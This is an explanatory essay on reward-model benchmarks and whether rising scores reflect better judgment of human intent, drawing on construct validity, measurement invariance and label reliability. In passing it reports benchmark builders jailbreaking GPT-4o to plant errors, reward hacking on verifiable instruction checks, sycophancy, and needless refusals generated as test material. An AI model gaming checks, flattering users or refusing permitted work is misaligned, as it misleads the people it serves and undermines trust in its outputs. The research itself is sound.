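# Do gains on reward-model benchmarks reflect better judgment of human intent?

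## How reward models are trained, used and scored

A reward model stands in for human judgment by scoring an answer to a prompt or picking the best of several. Language model developers need reward models because human annotators are slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a signal learned from human preferences. Every answer the model writes during training needs a grade, and no group of annotators can grade them all fast enough. Annotators therefore judge a limited sample, a reward model learns from their judgments, and the reward model grades the rest. The language model whose answers the scores select or shape is called the policy.

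Researchers compare reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts, each with two or more answers, one of which is usually labeled "better". Benchmark accuracy is the share of items on which the reward model ranks that answer first. The first such benchmark appeared in March 2024, and top scores have since climbed steeply on it and on several of its successors. How far these gains reflect better judgment of what people want depends on what a reward model's score represents and on who or what decided which answer was better.

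### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. An annotator reads the prompt and both answers and marks one answer as better. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) mention variants in which annotators grade the strength of their preference or rank four or more answers at once, but the data usually end up as pairs. The annotator is often a language model. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some of their reward models on a public set of 270,000 pairs in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had made every choice.

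To build a scalar reward model, the most common kind, developers copy a language model, take off the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs one number. No annotator ever says what the number should be. The link between numbers and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

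P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Only the gap between the scores counts. Adding ten points to both leaves the probability where it was, so the scale has no natural zero, and training does not settle how a score on one prompt compares with a score on another. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That comes to minimizing, on average over all pairs,

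loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The training loss on a pair of responses is log 2, about 0.69, when the reward model scores them equally. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that a reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave to three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The first answer correctly describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong. The third repeats the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The scores were 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. By the formula, the correct answer beats the short wrong one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.01)), or 50.2%, and the long wrong one with probability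 1 / (1 + exp(0.18)), or 45.5%. A benchmark that treats these as two separate pairs counts one win and one loss, so accuracy is 50%. A benchmark that requires the correct answer to beat both wrong ones counts one failure. The size of the margin doesn't affect accuracy in either format, so beating the short wrong answer by two points would have earned the same credit as beating it by 0.01.

A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a rationale before giving its verdict, and it has no built-in numerical score. It can be an ordinary chat model with a suitable prompt. Given two answers, it names the better one. For more than two, Malik and colleagues tried two methods: showing the model all the answers and asking for the best, or asking it to rate each one separately from 1 to 10. They reported whichever method worked better for each model. Several answers often received the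 same rating, so a two-way tie for first place earned half a point and a four-way tie earned a quarter.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy's weights. Developers can also train a model on the highest-scoring answers, which is called rejection sampling.

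RLHF proper changes the weights, usually with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The danger is that the reward model learned from a limited range of answers and the policy can wander outside it, to places where a high score means little. Pushing the score up past the point where true quality stops rising, or starts to fall, is over-optimization. To hold it back, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that the quantity to maximize becomes

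r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the policy before training. The logarithm, averaged over the current policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they are identical. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from where it started. Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their main PPO runs.

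Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers, without using a reward model during training. A reward model can still label the answers beforehand. The policy writes several answers, and the highest-scoring one becomes "chosen" and a low-scoring one "rejected". A DPO-trained policy also defines an implicit reward model, which scores an answer as β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Lambert and colleagues used this score to rank DPO-trained chat models alongside ordinary scalar reward models.

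Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. PPO also responds to the size of the gaps between their scores, which plain accuracy does not measure.

### Who decides which answer is better

RewardBench, built by Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has 2,985 prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer each, mostly from existing test sets. The basis for the label differs by section. In Chat (358 prompts), the chosen answer typically comes from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, for example GPT-4 Turbo and the small Alpaca 7B. Chat Hard (456) draws mainly on LLMBar, an earlier test for model judges, in which many rejected answers look polished but respond to a slightly different prompt. In Safety (740), the chosen answer is a refusal when the request is dangerous and a helpful reply when a harmless request contains alarming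 words. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code, and reference solutions to maths problems with a model's faulty solutions. People verified the chosen and rejected answers.

The RewardBench paper adds a fifth section, Prior Sets, which contains older test sets of human preferences. It gives this section half weight, partly because the data is noisy. Annotators disagree so often on such data that Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy at 60 to 70% for two well-known collections. This is one reason later benchmark builders looked for labels that do not depend on anyone's taste.

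*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which tests reward models against human preferences in one half and a less subjective standard in the other. The human-preference half contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The votes cover 20 models and more than 121 languages. Accuracy on this half is how often a reward model agrees with the individual voter, excluding ties. PPE also tests whether a reward model's combined judgments rank the 20 models in the same order as the votes do.

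The correctness half of PPE uses answers that a program can check. Frick and colleagues took prompts from five existing tests, in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, and had four language models generate 32 answers per prompt. Unit tests or answer matching then marked each of the 81,760 answers right or wrong. They dropped prompts on which a model's answers were all right or all wrong, since choosing among those answers could make no difference. They scored reward models on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and also on a curve showing the average correctness of the answer the reward model picks as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. A curve that bends downward shows over-optimization on a small scale, and many reward models produced one on the coding test. This half of PPE assumes that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to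 an incorrect one. That seems safe enough for a maths problem, but it leaves out everything else a person might want from an answer.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) also used program-checked labels in *JudgeBench*. To make the pairs difficult, they had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept those it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They reasoned that a model that cannot reliably solve a problem will also struggle to tell its good solutions from its bad ones. The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 in knowledge, 98 in reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, style offers few clues to which is correct. Generative judges see each pair twice with the order swapped, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore pass a quarter of the pairs, while a scalar reward model, which scores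 each answer separately, would pass half by chance.

RM-Bench pairs good answers with bad ones, which it produces differently in each domain. For code and maths, Liu, Yao and colleagues sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and used unit tests or known answers to separate right attempts from wrong ones. For chat, they used a jailbreak prompt to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own good answer, and human annotators confirmed that the original was sound and the error present. For safety, they used an over-cautious system prompt to produce needless refusals and an uncensored model to produce harmful replies. Each answer has three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing each chosen version with each rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three the styles match ("normal"), in three the correct answer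 has the more elaborate style ("easy"), and in three the wrong answer does ("hard"). In the Schrödinger example, comparing the correct answer with the short wrong one is a normal comparison, and comparing it with the longer wrong one is closer to a hard comparison.

These methods don't work for open-ended requests, where there is no program to run and no single fact to falsify. For such requests, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 as a judge. Its 3,197 prompts come from real users and cover 49 scenarios. Fourteen language models answered the prompts. GPT-4 listed five key features of a good answer to each prompt, then graded every answer on a five-point scale. Two answers formed a pair if their grades differed by less than 2.5 points but were not equal, which produced more than 18,000 pairs. Accuracy on RMB therefore directly measures agreement with GPT-4. In a sample, human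 annotators agreed with GPT-4's choice 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. RMB also has a best-of-N format, in which a reward model passes an item only if it ranks the winning answer above every losing one.

RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, uses nearly all of these sources of labels. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of the prompts are unpublished ones from real conversations with chatbots. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

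| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree that it is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | It matches the majority answer of strong models, with a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies a rubric on when to refuse, with a manual check of every item |
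| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to an altered prompt, so they are off topic by design |
| Ties | 102 | The authors wrote and checked lists of valid and invalid answers |

In Factuality, some of the wrong answers are natural mistakes and others come from models instructed to insert subtle errors. The authors discarded around 30% of the items in this domain because their two judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, disagreed. In Focus, they checked the method of altering prompts but not each item.

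Ties differs from the other subsets in that its prompts have several valid answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a good reward model should score them all above "brown" and close to one another. The Ties score is a weighted combination of two tests. The first is whether every valid answer outscores every invalid one. The second is whether the gap between valid and invalid answers is larger than the spread among the valid ones. If "red" gets 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0, the gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so the item passes both tests. If "red" got 5.0 instead, the item would still pass the first test, but the spread would be 2.4 and it would fail the second. A policy trained on that reward model would gain more reward by changing "green" to "red" than by changing "brown" to "green", even though only the second change corrects an error.

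The final RewardBench 2 score is the plain average of the six domain scores, however many items each domain has. One item in Ties therefore moves the total almost five times as much as one item in Focus.

### What the gains look like

Ai2's announcement, *RewardBench*, listed Starling-RM-34B first when the leaderboard launched in March 2024. In the table that Lambert and colleagues published later that year, the same model scored 81.4, and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B led with 89.0. By July 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported 95.1 for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best existing model in its comparison, and a higher score for its own new model, which has 8 billion parameters. A little of that rise comes from a difference between the tables, since the newer one gives ArmoRM 90.4. Scores on the easy parts were close to the maximum even earlier, with the seven leading models of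 2024 all between 96.9 and 99.4 on Chat.

The top models on RewardBench were also less varied than its long leaderboard suggests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had been trained on very similar data. The leaderboard, hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, is now frozen. It carries a warning that many of the top models were trained on unintentionally contaminated data, which usually means that test material leaked into the training set.

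Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench: INF-ORM fell from 95.1 to 76.5, and LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B from 95.0 to 72.5. Part of the drop comes from the stricter format, in which the correct response must outscore three others at once. A model that gets 95.1% of separate pairs right, with errors falling at random, would do this 0.951³ of the time, or 86%. If its errors cluster on the same prompts, the figure is higher. By this rough estimate, the format explains at most about half of INF-ORM's drop, and the rest must come from harder material. Format has the same effect within RMB, where GPT-4o got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of the best-of-N lists.

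The highest score in the RewardBench 2 paper is 84.1, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small scalar model from Skywork AI. It uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss but stands out for its training data, some 26 million preference pairs that people and language models filtered together. Its domain scores are uneven, with 98.4 on Focus, 96.7 on Safety and 66.3 on precise instruction following. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a generative judge, reached 79.5.

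A June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM* still ranks the Skywork model above the other scalar models. Its results on the older benchmarks show how much reward models' scores have risen since 2024.

| Benchmark | Chance level for a scalar model | A top reward model in the benchmark's own paper | A later scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 89.0 | 95.1 (INF-ORM, in Liu, Zeng and colleagues) |
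| RM-Bench | 50 | 70.1 | 92.8 (Skywork V2, in *Skill-RM*) |
| JudgeBench | 50 | 64.3 | 80.0 (Skywork V2, in *Skill-RM*) |
| RewardBench 2 | 25 | 84.1 | 84.1 (Skywork V2, in *Skill-RM*) |

By mid-2026, the aggregator page Wizwand's *reward modeling* listed higher scores, with best reported results of 97.8 on the original RewardBench, 92.1 on RewardBench 2, 96 on RM-Bench and 93.3 on JudgeBench. These scores need to be checked against the papers before they are compared, because papers do not all run the same test under the same name. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, leaves out the Ties domain, uses 500 further items to develop its method, and averages three runs over the rest. Its "RewardBench 2" score covers 1,263 of the 1,865 prompts, so it is not directly comparable with the 84.1.

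## What a benchmark score is supposed to measure

A RewardBench 2 score of 84.1 measures how closely a reward model's choices matched the benchmark's labels, averaged over six domains. Whether the model is also good at judging what people want depends first on what the labels represent. None of the benchmarks described so far includes a statement from the person who wrote the prompt about what they wanted.

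### Intent, preference and correctness

A label can stand for the asker's intent, a rater's preference or verifiable correctness. The asker's intent is what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, including needs the prompt leaves out. A rater's preference is the choice someone makes between the answers they are shown. Verifiable correctness means passing a check a program can run, such as a unit test, a word limit or a match with a known answer.

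On Chatbot Arena, people rate answers to their own prompts, so their votes reflect intent more closely than most labels do, although voters can still miss errors or be swayed by a confident tone. Hired annotators have to guess what a stranger wanted. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examines how much guessing this involves, using the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness would satisfy many readers but could be bad advice for someone with high blood pressure. The paper samples 3,580 prompts from five datasets for testing language models, and three models all classified 1,881 of them, just over half, as needing more context.

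The researchers then added follow-up questions and answers to these prompts as context ("Do you have hypertension?" "Yes."), and had raters compare answers with and without it. With context, agreement rose by about 3 to 5 points among human raters and about 3 to 10 points among language models acting as raters. For some pairs of models, the context changed which one raters preferred more often. The experiment shows that a label can depend on which asker the rater has in mind, but it can't show what the original askers wanted, because language models wrote the context.

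Even on a simple request, an answer can meet every stated requirement and still not do what the person intended. Suppose a manager asks for an apology to a customer in under 50 words, without the word "unfortunately". The answer "Sorry." passes both checks, but the manager can't use it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) studies tasks like this, where a model can earn reward from the checking program without doing the job properly. It measures answer quality separately, using a language model that rates each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and fit with the constraints.

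An answer can also be accurate but miss the request. Someone who asks for vegetarian recipes that take half an hour may get reliable vegetarian recipes that take two hours. *Beyond Facts* (2025) uses the term "intent hallucination" for omitting or misreading a condition in the query, which is a different failure from stating something false. Other prompts can be read in more than one way. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a model was asked "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" and answered, correctly, that the two characters have no names. The dataset's annotators had read the question as asking who plays the girl in the 2003 film. A language model acting as judge ignored the reference answer and marked the reply correct. A manual check of 30 answers found no other errors by the judge.

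Users may prefer a flattering reply even when it doesn't give them what they wanted. For example, a user might share a business plan with a serious flaw, ask for thoughts, and vote for the reply that praises it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) defines sycophancy as agreement with a user's premises or preferences despite contrary evidence. The user chose the wrong reply if they wanted to find out whether the plan would work, but perhaps not if they wanted encouragement, and we can't tell which they wanted from the vote alone. Using expert raters helps only partly. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two clinically trained experts rated how far replies soothed, reframed or endorsed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsing.

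The hardest case for a benchmark may be a student who pastes in an algebra problem, hoping for a hint. A full solution matches the answer key, and a rater who knows nothing about the student would probably prefer it too, so both correctness and preference favor a response the student didn't want. A benchmark that combines human votes with program-checked answers, as PPE does, would not reveal the problem, and an answer-matching program would mark the hint wrong because it contains no final answer.

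Intent can also change partway through a task. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tests reward models on agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. When a user changed the request midway, weak judges often favored the agent that completed the original plan.

### Four premises

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, divide an inference from a test score into data, a claim and a warrant, which is whatever connects the data to the claim. For a reward-model benchmark, the data are the items that the model got right and wrong. The claim is that a higher-scoring model is a better judge of what people want, and so a better guide for training or selecting answers. The warrant then needs four premises:

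1. The labels record what people want.
2. Models agree with the labels by detecting what people want, and not cues that accompany it.
3. The agreement holds for other styles, tasks and people.
4. Rank on fixed items predicts the quality of the policy obtained with the reward model.

Scores can rise even if one of these is false, so the rise itself is no evidence for any of them.

Premise 1 would fail if raters reversed their own choices on a second look, or if labels changed once raters learned what the asker needed. There is some evidence of reversals. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would rather receive and later repeated 75 of the comparisons. They picked the same answer in 68.0% of them, with 73.9% agreement where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small and comes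 from one task, but it suggests that labels are unreliable when the two answers are close. A program's labels don't change on a second look, so the strongest evidence against them would be askers who, like the student, had no use for the answer that passed.

Premise 2 would be false if a model's verdicts followed something other than quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, describe two tests. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the right verdict unchanged, and should change it when a small edit changes the right verdict. They ran both tests on seven language models that judged whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Reformatting a claim should not change the verdict. Replacing "this basin" with "all basins" in a claim about where a method works should, and human annotators confirmed the direction of such changes. The judges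 kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. A judge that always returned the same verdict would get a perfect score on the first test, so steadiness alone is weak evidence of good judgment.

Chen and colleagues also found that a simple predictor using only surface features of the answers, without judging their quality, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. To prevent a shortcut based on picking longer answers, RewardBench's builders had kept chosen answers no longer than rejected ones. This reversed the cue, so always picking the shorter answer would be right on 59.7% of pairs. These results don't prove that any particular reward model uses length, but they mean that agreement with the labels can't rule it out.

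Premise 3 would fail if a model's accuracy fell when the same content appeared in another style or language, or if the model agreed with one population's choices and not another's. Some drops in accuracy don't count against the premise, because the new items may be harder. Distinguishing these drops from the ones that do requires measurement invariance, defined below.

To test premise 4, researchers could use each of several reward models to train the same starting policy or select among its answers, keeping the method and budget the same. Independent judges would then compare the results. If the judges' ranking differed from the benchmark ranking, the premise would be false for that method. It could be false even if the other three premises were true, because a policy in training writes answers that its reward model happens to score highly, and a fixed test set contains few answers of that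 kind.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of qualities they couldn't observe. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. They distinguished construct validity from two simpler kinds. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast a later outcome, as when a block-handling test picks out good workers for an employer who has no interest in block handling itself. It has content validity if its items are a fair sample of the tasks of interest. Construct validity becomes the issue when no available outcome or set of tasks fully defines the quality being tested.

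Cronbach and Meehl's worked example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweat. But it doesn't show that test X measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. They then add more findings. Scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The ambition theory now looks weak, and each finding counts as evidence because it could have turned out otherwise.

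Benchmark accuracy shows that a reward model's scores correlate with a set of labels. Good judgment of human intent is one of several possible explanations for that correlation.

Cronbach and Meehl also warned that the standard used to check a test may be no better than the test. They imagined checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against the ratings of a psychiatrist who had called a patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. For reward models, the standard is the rater's vote, so a disagreement between model and rater might be the rater's mistake.

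A reward model could in principle come to judge intent better than the raters who trained it. Similarly, as Cronbach and Meehl point out, people first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and it later replaced that sense as the standard. But there were other reasons to trust the thermometer. Observers read it consistently, it gave steady melting points, and a theory of heat eventually explained why it worked. Benchmark accuracy cannot show that a reward model is better than its raters, because it counts every departure from the labels as an error.

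Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added a practical check that different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validation) and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validation). To test both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and tabulates all the correlations. In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings mostly reflected something about the method, perhaps how much the raters liked the child.

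Reward-model benchmarks can cause the same confusion. GPT-4 labeled RMB, and GPT-4o helped label two of RewardBench 2's domains. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's choices might score well on both because it learned similar preferences, and the two high scores would look like independent confirmation. Agreement between a benchmark based on human votes and one based on unit tests would be better convergent evidence, because the methods have less in common.

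Discriminant evidence is harder to find. In another of Campbell and Fiske's examples, three parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and with the matching parts of a general mental alertness test at 0.31 to 0.48. The test therefore failed to show that social intelligence was a separate ability. JudgeBench raises a similar doubt because its builders chose problems that are hard to solve, so a high score may depend a good deal on problem-solving ability. It is therefore a reasonable test of a judge for mathematics or code, but much weaker evidence of how well a judge can tell what people want from advice or an essay.

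Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated content, prediction and the rest as different kinds of evidence for one conclusion. He applied validity to the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it, not to the test itself. The U.S. professional standards for testing, quoted in Shepard (2016), *Evaluating test validity*, also tie validity to proposed uses. RewardBench scores could be good enough for weeding out poor reward models but a bad basis for choosing between the top two.

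One of the two main threats to validity that Messick named is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out important parts of the quality it is meant to measure. RewardBench 2's prompts provide good content evidence, since most come from real conversations. But many of its wrong answers are artificial, and choosing between a sound answer and a planted error may be unlike the comparisons a reward model makes in training.

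The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where something besides the quality being measured affects the score. Messick's examples include "construct-irrelevant easiness", when stray clues let some people answer correctly without the ability being tested. Language models pick up such clues too. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analyzes 1,348 models on 5,761 questions and finds that models with similar accuracy can get different ones right. This is partly because some models do better when the correct answer is "Yes" and others when it is "No".

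An average can also hide a mixture of abilities. Stewart and colleagues tested whether one underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain how 81 models performed on HarmBench, a safety test. They fitted statistical models to part of the results and predicted the rest. The best statistical model with a single tendency had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322. Using separate tendencies for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258. RewardBench 2's average covers domains that differ at least as much, and its top model did far better in some of them than in others.

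### How often benchmark builders check

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychologists themselves do this checking less often than their textbooks recommend. For language models, the best survey of current habits is *Measuring what Matters* (2025). Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

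Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Definitions in alignment benchmarks, such as that of "harmlessness", were often contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

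The review covers language model benchmarks in general, and its reviewers had to use some judgment to categorize papers. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale corrected for chance. But the 16.0% figure is low enough that the conclusion would hold even with a fair amount of miscoding.

The missing statistics matter for reward models because some of the test sets are small. JudgeBench has 350 pairs. If a scalar model gets 80.0% of them right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 350), or about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 76% to 84%. A two-point lead over a rival could easily be luck, though the rise from 64.3 to 80.0 since the benchmark appeared is much too large to be. Comparing the two models item by item can detect smaller differences, but that requires a separate test. The problem is worse when the top models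 have similar scores. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had become highly saturated, meaning that they no longer separated the leading models well.

In their recommendation on statistical methods, Bean and colleagues ask benchmark builders to describe any human raters and to use metrics that keep the spread of subjective judgments instead of collapsing them into one answer. They also show how a benchmark's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. They consider GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, generally valid for measuring performance on school maths, but are more cautious about reading it as a test of logical reasoning.

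### Measurement invariance

A measure is invariant if people with the same amount of the quality get the same expected results whatever group they belong to. Formally,

P(X | ability, group) = P(X | ability)

where X is the set of responses. Once ability is known, the group adds no information about how someone will respond. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* credits the general form of this definition to Mellenbergh. It allows groups to differ in their average scores, provided that the difference comes from ability. If the equation fails for a single item, that item shows differential item functioning (DIF).

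In a hypothetical example, researchers test 200 reward models, 100 trained on human votes and 100 trained on a language model's choices. They set aside two benchmark items and use each model's results on the rest to sort it into a weaker or a stronger band. Then they look at the two items.

| Item and training data | Weaker models that pass | Stronger models that pass | All models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
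| Item A, human votes | 8 of 20 (40%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72% |
| Item A, model's choices | 32 of 80 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48% |
| Item B, human votes | 8 of 20 (40%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72% |
| Item B, model's choices | 54 of 80 (67.5%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 72% |

On item A, the two groups' pass rates differ by 24 points, but there is no differential item functioning (DIF) because models of equal ability pass at equal rates. The gap arises because more of the vote-trained models are strong. Item B does have DIF, although the groups' overall pass rates are identical. At each level of ability, models trained on a language model's choices pass more often, perhaps because the right answer is in a style that the language model tends to choose.

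The Mantel-Haenszel method puts a number on this by comparing the odds of passing within each band and pooling the results. Both bands here contain 100 models, so the pooled odds ratio for item B is

(54 × 12 + 18 × 16) / (26 × 8 + 2 × 64) = 936 / 336 ≈ 2.8

For item A it is 640 / 640 = 1, which means no difference. In practice, researchers often estimate ability with item response theory, a family of statistical models that use the whole pattern of right and wrong answers.

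The result depends on how researchers define "equal ability". Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. On a handful of HarmBench items, models with similar overall refusal behaved differently depending on their developer. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models on how they refused the relevant type of request. A reward model that is good at maths and weak at safety could produce similarly misleading differences if researchers matched it with others on overall score.

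The equation applies to reward models in two ways. In the first, the reward models are the test-takers, and "group" means a condition such as an item's style, language or domain. A model with a given ability to recognize what people want should be equally likely to pass an item whether the right answer is in plain text or Markdown. RM-Bench's normal and hard comparisons vary the style while keeping the content nearly fixed.

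Research suggests that such failures are common in ordinary language model tests. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares English test items with their versions in other languages. On average, 48.3% of items in MGSM, a multilingual maths test, and 31.8% in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, showed significant differential item functioning (DIF). Across both tests, the typical shift in the chance of a correct answer was about 22 percentage points. These figures are for models answering questions, so they don't apply directly to models judging answers, but they show that translating an item can change what it measures.

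Some conditions should matter, though. Markdown may be part of a good answer if the asker wants a reference sheet, but it is noise if they want a fact. A lower score on coding than on chat may mean that the model is worse at judging code. Whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand which differences are part of good judgment, a decision Messick called "tricky and contentious" for human tests as well.

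In the other application, the human raters are the measuring instrument and an answer is the thing being measured. "Ability" becomes the answer's quality, X is the rating, and the groups are populations of raters. Invariance holds if equally good answers get the same ratings from each population. Psychologists face this problem when parents and teachers rate the same child, as in *Measurement invariance of Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder symptom criteria*. The paper compares it to checking that a weighing scale works the same way for boys and girls before comparing their weights.

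Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of raters who are asked which answer is more helpful. One may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for steps to take. Their votes differ because they are measuring different things, even if they would agree about which answer is the most informative. If people want different things, it may make sense for developers to train separate reward models for them, but if they read the question differently, developers need to rewrite the question. Asking the same raters again won't reveal which is the case, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer each time.

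## Whether the human labels record stable preferences

Premise 1, that labels record what people want, requires at least that raters would make the same choice if asked again. If a rater prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday, and nothing has changed in between, neither label gives a reward model much information about what the rater wants.

### Responses with no preference behind them

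In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotation responses don't reflect a preference at all. They start with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's survey answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave later. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Later experiments found that people also build preferences on the spot. For example, they choose A over B but then give B the higher score, or choose differently when "90% survival" is reworded as "10% mortality".

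The researchers accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are concerned about unfamiliar or value-laden material, and they sort responses to it into four kinds.

| Kind of response | Where it comes from | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but the task demands an answer | Ask again later. Ratings vary widely on content that gives no reason for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
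| Constructed preference | The rater judges by whatever stands out at the time | Reword the item without changing its meaning. The rating changes | Improve the question and interpret answers with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | Look for ratings that make no sense, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen raters |
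| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real view | Ratings hold across time and wording, and fit the rater's related views and actual choices | Train on it |

They then looked for these patterns in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a scale up to 100. In 136 of 683 candidate pairs, the researchers found that the same annotator had scored two similar items at least 15 points apart. That count overstates the problem because they matched items by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 pairs also had identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator may have liked one reply better.

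When the model also had to be the same, 44 cases remained, with score gaps of 15 to 90 points and an average gap of 35. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. A reader could find that reply either balanced or evasive.

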